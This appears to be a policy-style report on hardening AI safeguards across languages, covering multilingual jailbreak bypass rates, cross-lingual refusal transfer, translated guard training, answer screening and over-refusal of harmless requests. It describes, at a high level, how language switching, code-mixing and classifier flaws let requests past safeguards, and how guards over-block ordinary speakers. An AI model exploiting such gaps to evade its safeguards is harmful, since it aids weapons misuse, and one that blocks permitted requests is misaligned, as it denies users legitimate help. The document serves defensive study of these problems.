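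In the better of two versions, the average bypass rate across all nine languages fell by 75%, from 4.1% to 1.0%. It fell from 5.7% to 0.8% in the three held-out languages and from 3.4% to 1.1% in the six training languages, so the gains carried over. But the team graded only 100 attempts per language, so the gain in a typical held-out language is about five answers. The automated judge was also inaccurate in Swahili and Amharic, which makes the very low rates there (0.5% and 0.4% before hardening) hard to trust.

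Training on English alone did not work as well. It raised the bypass rate from 4.5% to 6.1% in Spanish, from 5.5% to 6.9% in Mandarin and from 4.7% to 7.0% in English itself, though it lowered the rate in Greek, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese. The quality of the data also mattered more than its language. The version trained on ordinary conversation data in English did better than the version that used machine translations, many of them poor. With the translations, the rate in Mandarin did not improve.

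*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) gives a more pessimistic picture for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Harmful English requests shift a model's internal state in a consistent direction, which earlier research linked to refusal. The team measured that shift by subtracting the average state for safe English prompts from the average for harmful ones. They then did the same in each African language and calculated how much of the English shift was present. A score of 100% would mean the full English shift was present, and a negative score would mean the state moved in the opposite direction.

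The full published figures cover three models in four languages. In 11 of the 12 combinations, less than 10% of the English shift was present, and for Hausa on Llama the figure was −1.6%. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27%. Native speakers also rewrote the requests with local references, and these versions scored about the same as literal translations, so cultural differences are probably not the main problem. In one case, Mistral complied with a harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, which suggests that it understood the request.

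Oppong and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational and comes from models that have 7 to 8 billion parameters and were not specifically trained to be safe in African languages. The models also break Amharic into many small fragments, which could distort the measurements.

These findings are compatible with the gains in *MULBERE*, since Dunca and colleagues trained in several languages and the three they held out all have a good deal of text online. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes a similar pattern, citing research by Shen and others in which safety training mainly helped languages that were well represented in a model's original training text. A developer can therefore hope to protect Greek by training on other languages, but should expect to fund work on Twi separately.

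### Translating the training data

A developer could rely less on transfer by translating its safety examples into every language it wants to cover. Astroware AI did this for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard that screens requests in 46 languages. It trained the guard on about 1.2 million examples, 37% of them in English.

In an early design, Astroware translated only the harmful examples. The guard learned to associate non-Latin scripts with danger and was nearly certain that a Chinese sentence about nice weather was unsafe. Astroware now pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and translates both.

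Translation also introduced errors that would be easy to miss. One model refused in Swahili to translate a request, and its refusal went into the data labelled as a harmless request. More than a quarter of another model's Yoruba output was repetition. An automated checker rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that a manual review found accurate, so Astroware switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

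Astroware held back 10% of the examples in well-resourced languages and up to 70% in those with the fewest resources, to test how well the guard generalised. This gives a better test in the languages where failure is most likely, but leaves less data to train on. The table shows the smaller of the two guards.

| Language group | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
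| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The small guard misses fairly few harmful requests in any language group, but at this setting it flags so many harmless ones that a developer could hardly use it for Indic or Southeast Asian languages. The larger version still flagged 60.7% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 52.6% in Southeast Asian languages. The small guard flagged only 4.3% of harmless requests on a separate set of English benchmarks, so the multilingual test is probably harder than ordinary traffic, and real users would probably see fewer false alarms.

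The group names probably also overstate what Astroware tested. The overall averages in its table work out correctly if "Indic" and "Southeast Asian" each stand for one language. This fits the outside benchmark Astroware used, whose only languages from those groups are Hindi and Thai. The table has no row for the seven African languages in the training data.

Astroware attributes the false alarms partly to a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% of its Indic data and 30.1% of its Southeast Asian data, against 45.4% for English. But the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for European languages (26.7%), and the guard does much better in those languages. Until somebody finds the cause, a funder has no strong reason to expect more translated data to solve the problem.

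### Translating requests into English

A developer can also cover a language without any training data in it by translating each request into English and running an English classifier on the translation. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues in which this approach beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. That study was about toxic text, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons.

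Translation can lose the detail that makes a request harmful. Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA give the example of a question about picking a lock, which becomes a question about opening one when translated into Hindi and back, and no longer looks unsafe. To filter out such cases, they translate each training example into the target language and back, and discard it if its safety label changes.

A developer could test whether translation is good enough for screening in a given language by translating a few hundred known harmful requests into that language and back, then counting how many the English classifier still catches. If it catches 95% of the originals and 70% of the round-trip versions, the round trip has removed about a quarter of the protection. The loss in real use is probably smaller, since a real request needs only one translation.

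This approach should work better against attackers who switch languages than against those who use their own. Someone who does not speak Yoruba has to rely on machine translation to write the request, so a machine can probably translate it back. A native speaker's request may contain idioms that the translator gets wrong. Translation systems based on language models may also refuse harmful text or soften it, and translation adds delay and cost.

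### Screening the answer

A useful answer to an attacker has to contain the dangerous information however the request is worded, so a developer can also screen what the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for CBRN weapons. Anthropic wrote rules for permitted and forbidden content, had a model generate examples of both, and varied the examples through paraphrasing, jailbreak techniques and translation into other languages. It then trained two classifiers on them. One reads the request. The other reads the answer as the model produces it, estimates at every step whether the full answer will be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate gets too high.

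In automated tests, the system with classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals of real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues do not break these results down by language. Translated training data is a good sign, but a developer cannot tell from it how well the classifiers worked in Hindi or Swahili.

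A small average increase in refusals could also hide a large increase in one language. If speakers of a language with 2% of traffic received all the additional refusals, their refusal rate would have risen by 19 points. There is no evidence that this happened, but the average cannot rule it out.

Later safeguards have not settled the question, since the summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes them without naming any languages. Astroware adopted the Constitutional Classifiers method for *HaloGuard 1.0* and publishes results by language group, but its guard does not screen answers.

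Screening answers also has drawbacks. The classifier has to work in the language of the answer, or the answer has to be translated into English as the model writes it, which means waiting for at least a full sentence. Some of the answer may already be on the user's screen by the time the classifier flags it. During Anthropic's red-teaming, an implementation mistake let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A sequence of answers can also be dangerous even if each looks harmless by itself.

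The delay may be worth accepting for a few subjects. A developer could hold back answers to advanced biology questions in poorly covered languages until it has translated and screened the whole answer. A Hausa-speaking student would wait several seconds longer, which is better than being refused.

### An order of work for a developer

The evidence supports doing the broad, cheap work first and then paying for individual languages that it fails to protect.

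1. Measure useful-bypass rates and refusals of harmless requests in every language the model handles well, following the procedure described earlier.

2. Set a minimum standard for all of those languages, covering both kinds of harm and over-refusal. Translating requests into English and screening answers can bring some languages up to the standard without any new training data.

3. Choose training languages for transfer. These will not simply be the top of the ranking, because five closely related languages may add little more than one. A developer could group languages in the way that Bansal and Mishra did and take the highest-ranked language with clean data from each group. It should translate harmless examples as well as harmful ones.

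4. Keep some languages out of training and test on them. At least one should have very little text online, and native speakers should write some of the test requests. If the held-out languages improve nearly as much as the training languages, adding more languages to the training set is probably unnecessary.

5. Spend the rest on languages that still fall short, in the order of the ranking.

Holding out a high-risk language for an experiment could leave its weakness in place. The developer can avoid this by running the experiment on an internal version and adding the held-out languages before release, but it will then need to hold out different languages next time.

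Hardening the last weak language matters much more for catastrophic misuse than for everyday harm. Suppose ten languages have equal numbers of users, and in each the rate of harmful everyday answers and the useful-bypass rate are both 12%. Broad training lowers both rates to 3% in nine languages but only to 11% in the tenth. The average everyday rate falls to 3.8%, which removes about two-thirds of the harm, but an attacker who can switch to the tenth language still succeeds 11% of the time. Bringing that language down to 3% then reduces the everyday average by only 0.8 points, but it reduces the attacker's success rate by 8 points.

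A developer that looks only at average results would probably stop after the broad training, which would be reasonable for a toxicity team but a serious mistake for a biosecurity team.

### What a funder can buy

Funders can pay for things that every developer needs and that none has much reason to provide for the others.

The cheapest work to fund is probably checking automated judges in each language. Oppong and colleagues considered these judges too unreliable in the four languages they studied, so they instead measured how likely the models were to begin a standard refusal. Dunca and colleagues used a judge that had been validated only in English. If native speakers graded a few hundred answers in Hausa, every later study in that language could use the grades to estimate its judge's error rate. Funders should pay for this early, because relying on a bad judge can lead them to spend the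 rest of the budget on the wrong language.

The next thing to fund is the time of native speakers who also know biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, who are scarce. A funder could pay for their training and security checks and share them among several developers and institutes. Ten people who each work for five organisations would be more useful than ten who work full-time for one company, although the developers would have to agree on confidentiality.

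Shared private test sets would give these people something lasting to work on. A government institute could store the questions securely, run them on each developer's model, and report the results to the developer by language. This is better than separate tests at each company, because attackers can switch from one company's model to another's. But a leak would expose dangerous questions in several languages at once, and developers might train their models to pass the test. The institute would need to replace some questions regularly and limit how much detail it reports.

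Funders who pay for training data should put quality before quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore, performed worse when its developers added naively translated data. When researchers trained open models to copy a stronger model's refusals, jailbreak success rates rose by up to 16.6 points until the researchers removed ambiguous refusals.

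The table compares what these purchases are likely to do for each kind of harm.

| Purchase | Catastrophic misuse | Everyday harm |
|---|---|---|
| Broad training chosen for transfer | Useful, but the weakest remaining language still limits the benefit | Probably the best value, since most speakers gain |
| Translating requests into English | A reasonable stopgap, especially against attackers who rely on translation | Likely to miss local insults and customs |
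| Screening answers about CBRN and cyber | The most direct protection | Almost no effect |
| Refusal training in one language | Valuable if that language is the weakest | Valuable if the examples include local harms |
| Native speakers with technical expertise | Needed to judge whether an answer would help an attacker | Some effect if they also grade medical advice |
| Shared private tests | Show which developers have the same gap | Little need for secrecy, so public tests are better |
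| Checking judges in each language | Prevents false reassurance | Prevents false reassurance |

A funder that cares mostly about fairness would focus on the purchases that help with everyday harm, and might add tests for harms specific to one country. NVIDIA's team tried to automate part of this by having a model adapt English examples to other cultures. For instance, a question about obtaining a fake Social Security card became one about a fake Aadhaar card, India's identity document. Another model rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, and the team acknowledges that some were superficial. This method could produce a first draft for native speakers to correct, but funders would still need to ask them which harms they face.

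### Signs that the work is failing

Ordinary speakers may get more refusals after their language is hardened. This is easy to miss because the bypass rate doesn't count harmless requests that get blocked, so a safeguard that blocks everything in Thai has a bypass rate of zero. Suppose speakers of a language send a million requests a day, and ten of them seek help with a weapon. A classifier that blocks nine of the ten and 0.5% of harmless requests will block about 5,000 harmless requests a day. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it will block about 50,000.

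Applying the strictest classifier only to dangerous subjects reduces the number of harmless requests it blocks. If 1% of a million daily requests concern biology, a 5% false-alarm rate blocks about 500 harmless requests a day. But these will come largely from students, nurses and scientists, who have the most legitimate need for the answers. A developer should therefore report over-refusal on biology questions in each language, as well as over-refusal overall.

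Improvements may also disappear when native speakers write the test. A guard trained on machine-translated requests will score too well on a test made with the same translation software. A developer can check for this by testing the guard on two sets of requests about the same subjects, one translated from English and one written by native speakers. If the bypass rate falls from 15% to 4% on the translated set but only from 15% to 12% on the native set, most of the apparent progress is an artefact of translation, and more translated data is unlikely to help.

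Hardening a language may also move the weakness to text that mixes languages. In tests that Lemofouet and colleagues summarise, mixed-language requests got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. Those models are old, and the problem is not universal, since Akinode and colleagues found slightly fewer harmful answers when they mixed African languages with English. But each translated example in *HaloGuard 1.0* is in a single language, and Astroware acknowledges that the guard only partly covers mixed text. A developer that hardens Hindi should test mixtures of Hindi and English before declaring the work finished, including harmless ones to check that the guard does not block ordinary conversation.

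Lastly, the numbers may look fine because they were measured on a model that nobody uses any more. For example, a guard that worked well with short answers may do worse with a new model that writes long ones.

### When to rank again

Repeating the full measurement for every small update would use up money that should go to hardening. A developer could instead run a small check on each new model before release. Harmless technical questions would show whether the model has become more competent in a language, and a few hundred general harmful requests would show whether its refusals have kept up. If earlier models were too weak in a language to be useful to an attacker and the new model scores close to its English level, that language should go straight to the secure CBRN and cyber tests.

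Some changes justify a new ranking even if the model itself is the same:

- The developer replaces or retrains a classifier, or changes its threshold.
- It trains the model on a new language, which can weaken existing safeguards.
- It improves the English safeguards substantially, which moves the cut-off for attackers who can switch.
- Investigators find people seeking help with weapons in a language that the ranking placed low.
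- Native-written tests contradict the results on which the ranking was based.

A funder's ranking should change more slowly, because training experts and building a test set take longer than the gap between two model releases. A funder that dropped Hausa whenever one new model did well in it would never finish a useful test. Committing to a language for several years makes more sense, with an annual check on whether at least some widely used models are still weak in it. Even if none are, the experts and the judge checks will still be useful for testing the next models.
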